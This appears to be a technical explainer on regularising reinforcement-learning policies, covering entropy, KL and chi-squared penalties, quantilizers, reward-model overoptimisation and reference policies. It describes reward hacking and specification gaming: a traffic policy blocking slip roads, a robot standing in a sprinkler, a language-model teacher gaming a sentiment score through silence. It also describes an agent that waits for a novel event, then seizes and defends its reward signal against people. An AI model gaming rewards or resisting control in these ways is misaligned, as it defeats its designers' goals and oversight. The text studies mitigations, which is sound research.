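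No entropy bonus can give exact protection against changes in the environment. Ashlag and colleagues prove this with the case where every action in every state earns the same reward. Changing the transitions then cannot affect the return, so the matching penalty must be zero. Entropy doesn't depend on the reward, so a bonus that is zero in this case would be zero for every other reward too, and would give no protection.

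Derman and colleagues avoid the problem with a penalty that also depends on the values of the states. For errors of limited size, the penalty has a simple formula, so the planner doesn't have to search for the worst environment at every step. In a five-by-five grid, planning took 0.03 seconds, compared with 119 seconds for a standard robust method. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to agents that learn from experience.

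### Does entropy make an agent cautious?

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at each of 100 steps, and its choices have no later effects. Nine actions are harmless and earn 0. The tenth is hazardous and earns −1. Without a regulariser, the agent never takes the hazardous action. With an entropy weight of 1, it does so with probability

exp(−1)/(9 + exp(−1)) ≈ 3.9%

at each step. The probability that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 98%.

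If we replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards a reference policy that takes the hazardous action once in 10,000 steps, the probability of at least one hazardous action in 100 steps falls to about 0.4%.

Lowering the entropy weight would also make the hazardous action rare, but only if the reward is right. The table shows how often the agent takes that action at each step when the training reward for the hazard is −1, when the designers have left the hazard out of the reward, and when the reward favours it by mistake.

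| Training reward for the hazard | Entropy, α = 1 | Entropy, α = 0.1 | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.9% | 0.0005% | 0.004% | below 0.000001% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 23% | 99.96% | 0.03% | 69% |

If the reward omits the hazard, an agent with an entropy bonus takes the hazardous action one time in ten, whatever the bonus's weight, while an agent with a KL penalty takes it one time in 10,000, the same rate as the reference policy. If the reward favours the hazardous action, only the heavier KL penalty keeps it rare, though a stricter divergence could give more protection.

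The difference comes from how far the opponent in the game can lower the hazard's reward. With a weight of 1, the limit is log 10 ≈ 2.3 under the uniform reference and log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 under the cautious one, so the cautious reference protects the policy against a hazard that is much worse than it looks.

A KL penalty pulls the agent towards the reference policy, so a reckless reference makes the agent less cautious. If the reference takes the hazardous action half the time, a penalty of weight 1 raises the agent's rate of taking it to 27%, even with the correct reward of −1. A reference learned from recordings may also give the action the wrong probability.

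Entropy doesn't discourage gambling either. Suppose a safe action earns 0.01, and each of nine bets wins or loses 100 with equal probability. An agent that maximises average reward takes the safe action. With an entropy weight of 1, the agent bets about 90% of the time, because nine of the ten actions are bets. Its average reward over the worst 5% of outcomes falls from 0.01 to −100. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any entropy weight, some task makes this kind of loss arbitrarily large, whether the regulariser is action entropy or state entropy.

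The danger grows when acting safely requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent that picks a number between −1 and 1 at each of two steps. A negative number at the first step leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if it picks a number within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it picks.

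With an entropy weight of 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the good state has a soft value of about −0.62 and the bad state about −0.30. The optimal regularised policy therefore heads for the bad state nearly 60% of the time, even though it would almost never miss the narrow range in the good state. The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent's actions make no difference there, so it can act freely.

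Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic settled on the wrong half of the range in this task, while PPO chose the correct half. They also prove that adding such states to a task with continuous actions can make the entropy-regularised optimum favour any behaviour at a chosen state, without changing the best policy for plain reward. More training or better exploration cannot correct this, because the objective itself favours the wrong behaviour.

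They found a similar failure with a simulated quadrotor drone that had to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned the task with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model, on which PPO succeeded. The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so the two-step task is clearer evidence.

Regularising towards a cautious reference policy would solve the two-step task. Suppose an expert chooses the good state 99% of the time and, once there, stays within the narrow range 99% of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards this expert, the optimal policy chooses the bad state only about 0.1% of the time.

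## Choosing the divergence: how strictly rare behaviour is limited

A cautious reference protects a policy only if the regulariser keeps the policy from doing much more of what the reference rarely does. In the hazard example, the reference took the hazardous action once in 10,000 steps. A KL penalty of weight 0.1 still let the policy take it 69% of the time when the reward favoured it by mistake. Other divergences are much stricter about such rises. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, while the χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself:

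χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[π/π0] − 1.

Stricter still is a cap, which sets a maximum for the ratio and applies to every action.

### One rare event under three limits

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under π0, and a cap keeps π/π0 at or below 10. The event's probability under π can then be at most 1 in 100,000. The cap also limits both divergences. KL is the average of log(π/π0) under π, so it is at most log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. To get χ², we average π/π0 under π and subtract 1, so it is at most 9.

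A policy can meet either of these budgets without respecting the cap. Let ε be the event's probability under π0 and p its probability under the trained policy. The cheapest way to reach p is to multiply everything inside the event by one factor and everything outside it by another, because uneven changes only add to the divergence. The divergences are then

KL = p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

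χ² = (p − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)).

When ε is one in a million, a KL budget of log 10 ≈ 2.30 allows the event up to about 20% of the time, since at p ≈ 0.20 the first term of the KL formula is 2.48 and the second is −0.18. A χ² budget of 9 allows it up to about 0.3% of the time, since the χ² formula reaches 9 when p − ε is three times √(ε(1 − ε)), which gives p ≈ 0.003.

| Probability under π0 | Cap of 10 | χ² budget of 9 | KL budget of log 10 |
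|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0095% | 13% |

Under the cap, the highest possible probability falls in proportion to ε. Under χ² it falls roughly with √ε, and under KL only with the logarithm of 1/ε. (A budget on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event, would allow the same increase however rare the event was.)

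If the event is a disaster that costs a million, the reference policy's expected cost is 1. The trained policy's expected cost can reach 10 under the cap, about 3,000 under the χ² budget and about 200,000 under the KL budget.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built an agent design called the quantilizer around the cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. The design was meant to address agents that maximise a goal with something important missing, such as a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

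A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under the reference. It then chooses among them in the reference's proportions. For the earlier demonstrator, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the third action half the time and the second the other half. A program can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the reference and picking one of the best ten at random. This method needs a very large number of draws when q is very small.

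No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] ≤ E_π0[c] / q,

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. If the reference does little harm on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much.

The quantilizer also has the highest proxy reward of any policy that satisfies this bound for every possible cost. Because a cost can fall on a single action, the bound holds for all costs only if no action a has probability above π0(a)/q. The quantilizer maximises proxy reward under that limit by giving actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-reward action, until the probabilities sum to 1.

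The guarantee depends on how the proxy can be wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown part, and assumes this part averages at least −k under the demonstrations. If the unknown part is never positive, so the proxy can only overrate actions, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. No other policy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee.

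If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. An opponent can then make an action the quantilizer favours disastrous, and balance the average by making an action it avoids wonderful. Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee in that case. A related problem arises when ordinary actions already have large harms and equally large benefits, because a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q and lose the benefits.

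Carey tested the idea on three games by cloning only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all three, because the reinforcement learners exploited the proxy. A 0.01-quantilizer also did clearly better than plain imitation in a hopping task, where the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, so the experiments support the claim that quantilizers defend against exploiting the proxy more than they support the theory's predictions of when quantilizers help.

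### From KL to a cap

Taylor also proposed a family of regularisers that joins the KL penalty to the quantilizer. It uses the Rényi divergence of order m,

D_m(π‖π0) = (1/(m − 1)) log E_π[(π/π0)^(m−1)].

As m approaches 1, this divergence becomes KL. At m = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as m goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. The three budgets in the table each limit it to log 10 nats, at orders 1, 2 and infinity. Because the divergence never falls as m increases, capping the ratio at 10 also enforces the other two budgets.

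When the policy maximises reward minus a weighted Rényi penalty, the optimum at order 1 is the usual policy proportional to π0 exp(r/β). At infinite order it is a quantilizer, with q determined by the penalty weight, the rewards and the reference policy. Intermediate orders give policies between these two.

The next table compares three orders of the divergence on the demonstrator's three actions, with the same budget for each order. The budget is 1.59 nats, the divergence of the earlier optimum with β = 0.2.

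| Order | Optimal probabilities | Largest ratio π/π0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.06, 0.27, 0.66 | 13 | 0.80 |
| 2 (χ²) | 0, 0.58, 0.42 | 8.5 | 0.71 |
| Infinite (cap) | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 4.9 | 0.62 |

Using a higher-order divergence limits the rarest action more tightly but lowers the proxy reward obtained. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the proxy reward is to be inaccurate for that action.

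Taylor used Sudoku to object to the whole family. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI can't do it the way a person does. A reference trained to imitate the person will then rarely fill in the grid correctly. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, a cap of 10 holds the AI to one success in 100,000, even though the AI can solve the puzzle. A KL budget of log 10 would allow a 20% success rate, but it wouldn't ensure that the AI reaches the solution in anything like a human way. The limits apply equally to disasters and correct answers, so a strict divergence is attractive only when the reference already does good things fairly often.

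### Why Tsallis entropy drops poor actions

At orders 2 and infinity, the worst of the three actions has a probability of exactly zero, which never happens with KL. The same thing happens when a designer replaces ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy, which appeared earlier among the penalties that protect against reward errors. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, use the bonus

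(α/2) E_π[1 − π(a)] = (α/2)(1 − Σ π(a)²).

Ordinary and Tsallis entropy differ in how much the bonus increases when an action with no probability is given a little. With ordinary entropy, the slope of the bonus is −α(log π(a) + 1), which goes to infinity as π(a) approaches zero, so adding a little probability raises the objective however bad the action is. With Tsallis entropy, the slope is α/2 − απ(a), which is at most α/2. If the action's value is low enough, this increase doesn't make up for the lost reward, and the action's probability stays at zero.

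The optimal policy is

π(a) = max(Q(a)/α − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. For rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and α = 1, τ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Ordinary entropy with the same weight gives 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The worst action returns to the Tsallis policy only when α exceeds 1.5.

This also limits the reward that a policy loses to randomness. In a single decision among n actions, the loss is at most α(n − 1)/(2n) with Tsallis entropy, which is always less than α/2. With ordinary entropy, the limit is α log n. For 1,000 actions, the limit is about 0.5α with Tsallis entropy and 6.9α with ordinary entropy. Lee and colleagues found that their method's advantage grew as they divided a continuous range of actions more finely, as we would expect from these limits.

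A policy that drops poor actions avoids a hazard only if the reward makes it a poor action. In the earlier example with nine harmless actions and one hazard worth −1, an agent with Tsallis entropy never takes the hazard for any α up to 9. But if the designers leave the hazard out of the reward, the agent takes it 10% of the time, as it would with ordinary entropy. If the hazard earns 1 more than the other actions and α = 1, the Tsallis agent takes it every time, compared with 23% of the time for ordinary entropy.

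Tsallis entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to a χ² penalty towards the uniform policy, just as ordinary entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty. Under a uniform reference, the hazard isn't rare. The bonus therefore removes actions with low reward, which is useful only when the reward is accurate for them.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave early evidence, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, on how far a language model can diverge from its starting point before its reward becomes unreliable. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. As the language models moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

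For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π0),

and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large. Since KL is d², a run that has reached about 7.4 times the best divergence has lost everything it gained.

Larger language models started with better scores than smaller ones and gained less from optimisation, but their scores peaked at similar divergences. In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given as good a gold score.

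*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. The overall shape of the study's curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the results. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Such models often exploit response length, but correcting for length didn't prevent the results from getting worse.

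One explanation for the decline is that models start producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted responses by whether they contained a token that this data would not support in its context. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.1% of comparisons between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

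Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It kept improving the gold score at divergences where the scores of models with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. The method is strict in a different way, since it restricts which tokens the policy may choose but lets a rare supported token become as common as the reward makes it. It also relies on the reward model being accurate within its own data.

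### Heavy-tailed errors

The 20% in the first table may seem tolerable if the proxy's errors are small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few errors are enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger under the reference policy.

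A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so its average is 1.5. A policy that behaves like the reference but produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains about 15 in proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in 1 response in 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With sufficiently rare and large errors, the gain can be arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small.

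The true reward hardly changes, because the policy differs from the reference in so few responses. Monitoring only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would show a huge improvement from a tiny change in behaviour.

In the earlier formula, Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. A heavy tail makes this average infinite for every β, however large, so the regularised objective has no maximum.

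Stricter divergences do much better in this example. The policy that aims for errors above 1,000 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, and the one that aims for errors above a million has a divergence of about 100 million. A χ² budget of 9 limits the average error to at most 4.1, since the average cannot rise by more than √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference. Capping the probability ratio at 10 limits it to 3.2, the average of the worst tenth. But χ² gives this protection only if the error has a finite variance under the reference. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same trick can make the average error arbitrarily large within a χ² budget. A cap still limits the average error because the reference average is finite.

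With light tails, KL is enough to limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove a result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit. They acknowledge that independence is probably false in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's length.

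They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, which means a light tail. Random strings of tokens gave roughly normal scores from the smaller model and an ambiguous plot from the larger one. They also used a search program to look for token sequences that scored extremely well. The best sequence it found was a very poor way to exploit the reward model, because using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

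These measurements suggest that KL penalties weren't failing catastrophically with reward models of that kind. But they cover only two models, both small by current standards, and they track the total score rather than the error. A designer can rule out catastrophic failure by capping the reward. The first table still applies, though, and a mistaken reward within the cap can make a one-in-a-million response common.

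The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the true reward might rise too. They expect worse results if developers hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme.

### A guarantee from correlation

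A finite variance is enough for a general guarantee in terms of χ². Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar situations. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The paper therefore assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy earns.

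To derive the guarantee, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The proxy P can then be written as

P = ρT + √(1 − ρ²) N,

where T is the true reward and N is a remainder with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with T. The trained policy can raise the average of N by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives

E_π[T] ≥ (1/ρ) ( E_π[P] − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ).

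Both averages are gains over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, and χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the proxy has risen by only 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that the true reward has risen.

Two rewards can be highly correlated and still disagree about disasters that the reference policy rarely causes. Suppose they agree except in a one-in-a-million event, where the true reward is 100 standard deviations lower. The correlation is still 0.995. A policy with a χ² divergence of 9 can cause the event 0.3% of the time and lose 0.3 standard deviations of true reward, which is close to the theorem's limit. With a KL budget of log 10, the loss can reach 20 standard deviations.

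The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a less reliable proxy needs a heavier penalty. But nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true reward. The trained policy must also avoid anything the reference policy never does.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by solving for the worst true reward that has the given correlation. The guaranteed gain becomes

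ρ E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − E_π[P]²).

With the same numbers as before, it rises from 0.375 to 0.46. The improvement comes from accounting for the divergence that went into raising the proxy, which can't also have gone into exploiting the proxy's errors.

Huang and colleagues had already proposed a χ² penalty for language models in 2024, in a method called χ² preference optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as similar to direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of human comparisons without training a separate reward model. They say the case for χ² preference optimisation is mainly theoretical.

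With a KL penalty, raising a response's ratio π/π0 from 1 to 200,000 in the optimal policy takes a reward advantage of β log 200,000 ≈ 12β. With a χ² penalty of the same weight, it takes about 400,000β, because the required advantage grows with the ratio rather than its logarithm. This makes χ² appealing here, since a modest error in the learned preferences can't make an extremely rare response common.

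### Penalising actions or occupancy

When a policy makes many decisions, the designer also has to choose what the divergence compares. It can compare the two policies' choices in each state the trained policy visits (a penalty on actions), or how often the policies visit each state or state-action pair (a penalty on occupancy).

Small changes in action can add up to large changes in state. Suppose a controller gives a patient regular doses of insulin, each dose moves the patient's glucose by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing else corrects the level. A policy that shifts the average effect of each dose by 0.1 has a KL divergence from the original of 0.005 nats per decision. After 100 doses, the average level has shifted by one standard deviation of the accumulated randomness. After 10,000, it has shifted by ten, so the two policies leave patients in completely different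 conditions. The penalty is still 0.005β per dose, so a proxy that rewards the new condition by more than that at every step will outweigh it.

Caps on single actions can fail in the same way. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy chooses between the two by flipping a coin. Even a policy that always makes the same choice only doubles that choice's probability, so it respects a cap of 2. But over a million minutes, the program could encode any million-bit computer program in its trades, and the coin would produce that sequence with probability 1/2^1,000,000. If another machine ran the record of trades as code, the cap would have given no protection. A cap on the whole sequence would prevent this, but it would also prevent many harmless improvements that need a long run of unusual choices.

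Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They compared the alternatives in five tasks. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed, and an unpenalised policy raised it by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway. The pandemic proxy ignored the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. In the tomato task, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. In the fifth task, a language model was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward.

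The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better throughout. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
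| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

Every penalty prevented the worst hacking. In glucose control, the penalties on actions left patients slightly worse off than the reference did, while both penalties on occupancy left them much better off. Nearly all of that gain came from comparing occupancy rather than actions, since changing KL to χ² added only 1,300 points to a gain of over 24,000. χ² helped most clearly in the tomato task, where it raised the score from 6.86 to 9.17.

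A chatbot that writes a single response has no later states to drift into, so the two kinds of penalty are the same and the last two dashes mark redundant comparisons. In this setting, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). The two kinds of penalty differ again for agents that use tools over many turns.

A designer should expect worse results than these in practice, for two reasons. The researchers chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Nobody can calculate occupancy ratios exactly in a large task, so a separate discriminator network has to estimate them by learning to tell the two policies' experience apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator had too little training, so policies still visited states that the reference never reached, where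 the penalty should have been unlimited. More training reduced these visits in the tasks where they occurred.

Liu and colleagues' new method, which optimises their sharper bound, had better worst-case scores than the original. This result partly just confirms that the method optimises its own objective. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

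### When no weight separates hacking from improvement

A better divergence doesn't help if the behaviour the designer wants is too far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In each of four small gridworlds, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the proxy, and the intended policy, which they trained on the true reward. They checked whether any weight λ on an occupancy penalty would rank the intended policy first.

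Let J be a policy's proxy reward and D its divergence from the reference, with subscripts O for the intended policy, H for the hacking policy and F for the reference. The intended policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight λ is below (J_O − J_F)/D_O. If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the intended policy, λ must also be above (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) for the intended policy to beat it. Suppose the proxy rewards are 0 for the reference, 10 for the intended policy and 20 for the hacking policy, and the intended policy's divergence is 2. If the hacking policy's divergence is 5, any λ between about 3.3 and 5 works. If it is 3, no λ works, because λ would have to be both above 10 and below 5. If the hacking policy earns more proxy reward and is no further from the reference than the intended policy, no penalty on this divergence can favour the intended policy.

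The table gives the share of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed. "Soft" policies choose actions with probabilities that depend smoothly on the actions' estimated values. The ε-greedy policies use ε = 0.05.

| Policies and penalty | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
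| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In most cases, a weight large enough to rank the hack below the intended policy also ranked the intended policy below the reference. Changing the divergence made some difference for the ε-greedy policies but none for the soft ones. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear ten times as valuable as diamonds, no weight ranked the intended policy above both the hack and the reference in any run.

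This test only ranks three finished policies. Training with an occupancy penalty could find a fourth that improves on the reference without hacking, even if it falls short of the intended policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato task, such training did improve on the reference. The test is therefore evidence that occupancy penalties often can't recover the best behaviour, and weaker evidence that they can't help at all.

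Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the learner's experience instead. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their program forecasts the policy with and without it, scores both forecasts by the learner's current values, and discards the experience if it would lower the score. The method came close to the intended policy's performance in all four gridworlds and in three robot tasks. It needs a starting set of experience without hacking, and it cannot catch a hack that already scores well by the learner's current values.

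The inequalities also suggest a remedy within the penalty approach, which is to use a reference closer to the intended policy. This reduces D_O, which raises the upper limit on λ and, as long as the hack stays equally far from the reference, reduces the lower limit.

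## Choosing the reference policy: why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

A reference closer to the intended policy would help, but designers usually can't write that policy down, so they train an imitator on recordings of people and use it as the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy can stay close to the imitator and still do things those people would never have done.

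### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Let π_E be the demonstrators' policy, π0 the imitator and π the policy trained for reward. Behaviour cloning makes KL(π_E‖π0) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π0) small. But a designer who trusts the demonstrators wants KL(π‖π_E) to be small, and the first two don't guarantee this because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

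The paper's counterexample has two outcomes, pressing a button or not pressing it. The demonstrators never press it, while the imitator and the trained policy both press it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(π_E‖π0) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, and KL(π‖π0) is zero. But KL(π‖π_E) is infinite, because the trained policy sometimes presses the button and the demonstrators never do.

The cloning objective barely penalises the imitator for this error because it averages over the demonstrators' actions. For example, the clone in the corridor gave the wrong lever a probability of 0.1, although no demonstrator had ever pulled it. Optimising for reward can then make such an action much more likely.

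### What an open-minded imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that follows Bayes' rule. The imitator treats every computer program that outputs action probabilities as a possible demonstrator, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. Whenever the real demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights. It predicts the next action with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is Solomonoff induction, a 1960s formalisation of Occam's razor.

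Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Every program on the list has a twin that behaves identently until E happens and then switches to maximising reward. The twin needs Δ extra bits of code, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Because E has never happened before, the twin has predicted every recorded action as well as the original, so the recordings cannot reduce its relative weight. The twins therefore still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E occurs. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward maximiser gives it.

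The log-ratio between the two policies is therefore at most Δ bits for every sequence, which gives

KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d,

where π is a policy with an expected score above v. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the function that scores a history (usually the sum of its rewards), and d is a constant for the planning code. The number v can be anything below the best achievable score, and p is the probability that the Bayesian model gives to the history so far. Choosing v so that the product v·p is easy to describe keeps the third term small.

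The policy incurs this divergence only once. If Δ is 1,000 bits, or about 690 nats, and the agent takes a million actions after the switch, the average is about 0.0007 nats per action. With weight β, the total penalty is at most 690β, while the extra reward can keep accumulating. The agent can also imitate its reference until a suitable event occurs, without adding to the divergence.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone produces simple new events, since "step one billion" is easy to describe and is new when it arrives. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new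 road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Rudner and colleagues found the opposite fault in neural networks trained to imitate, which were too certain in unfamiliar states. The Bayesian imitator is properly uncertain, and the reward maximiser exploits this uncertainty.

### How much the theorem assumes

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate its bias towards short programs, but they accept that results about exact Solomonoff induction may not hold in practice. They also assume that the agent acts in one long episode without resets, and that it can find a near-optimal policy.

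The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy fits within a budget of Δ. The best policy within that budget must then score at least as well, but this is dangerous only if some policies that score this well are harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could seize control of its own reward signal and defend it against people.

The size of Δ matters too. The researchers describe d as small but don't estimate it, and program lengths depend on the programming language. A budget of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, which leaves very little room for a program that recognises an event and plans ahead. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a long-lived agent with a small penalty on each action than for a chatbot with a tight budget for each conversation.

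### A teacher that stopped talking

The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained only the teacher, using the original model as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode.

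A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a network that limits the total divergence in each episode to 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't ensure silence every time, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

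Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty messages, the original model also gives more empty messages a high probability, so sending them adds little to the total. The researchers then doubled the episode length without changing the budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

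GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better (%) | Judged more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model over 10 nats | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Original model over 20 nats | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10 nats over 20 nats | 82.3 | 85.7 |

The experiment supports the argument's claims that a predictive model leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people rarely show, and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify that behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Nothing unprecedented happened in these conversations either, and the experiment didn't vary the amount of training data, so it didn't test the prediction that more demonstrations barely help.

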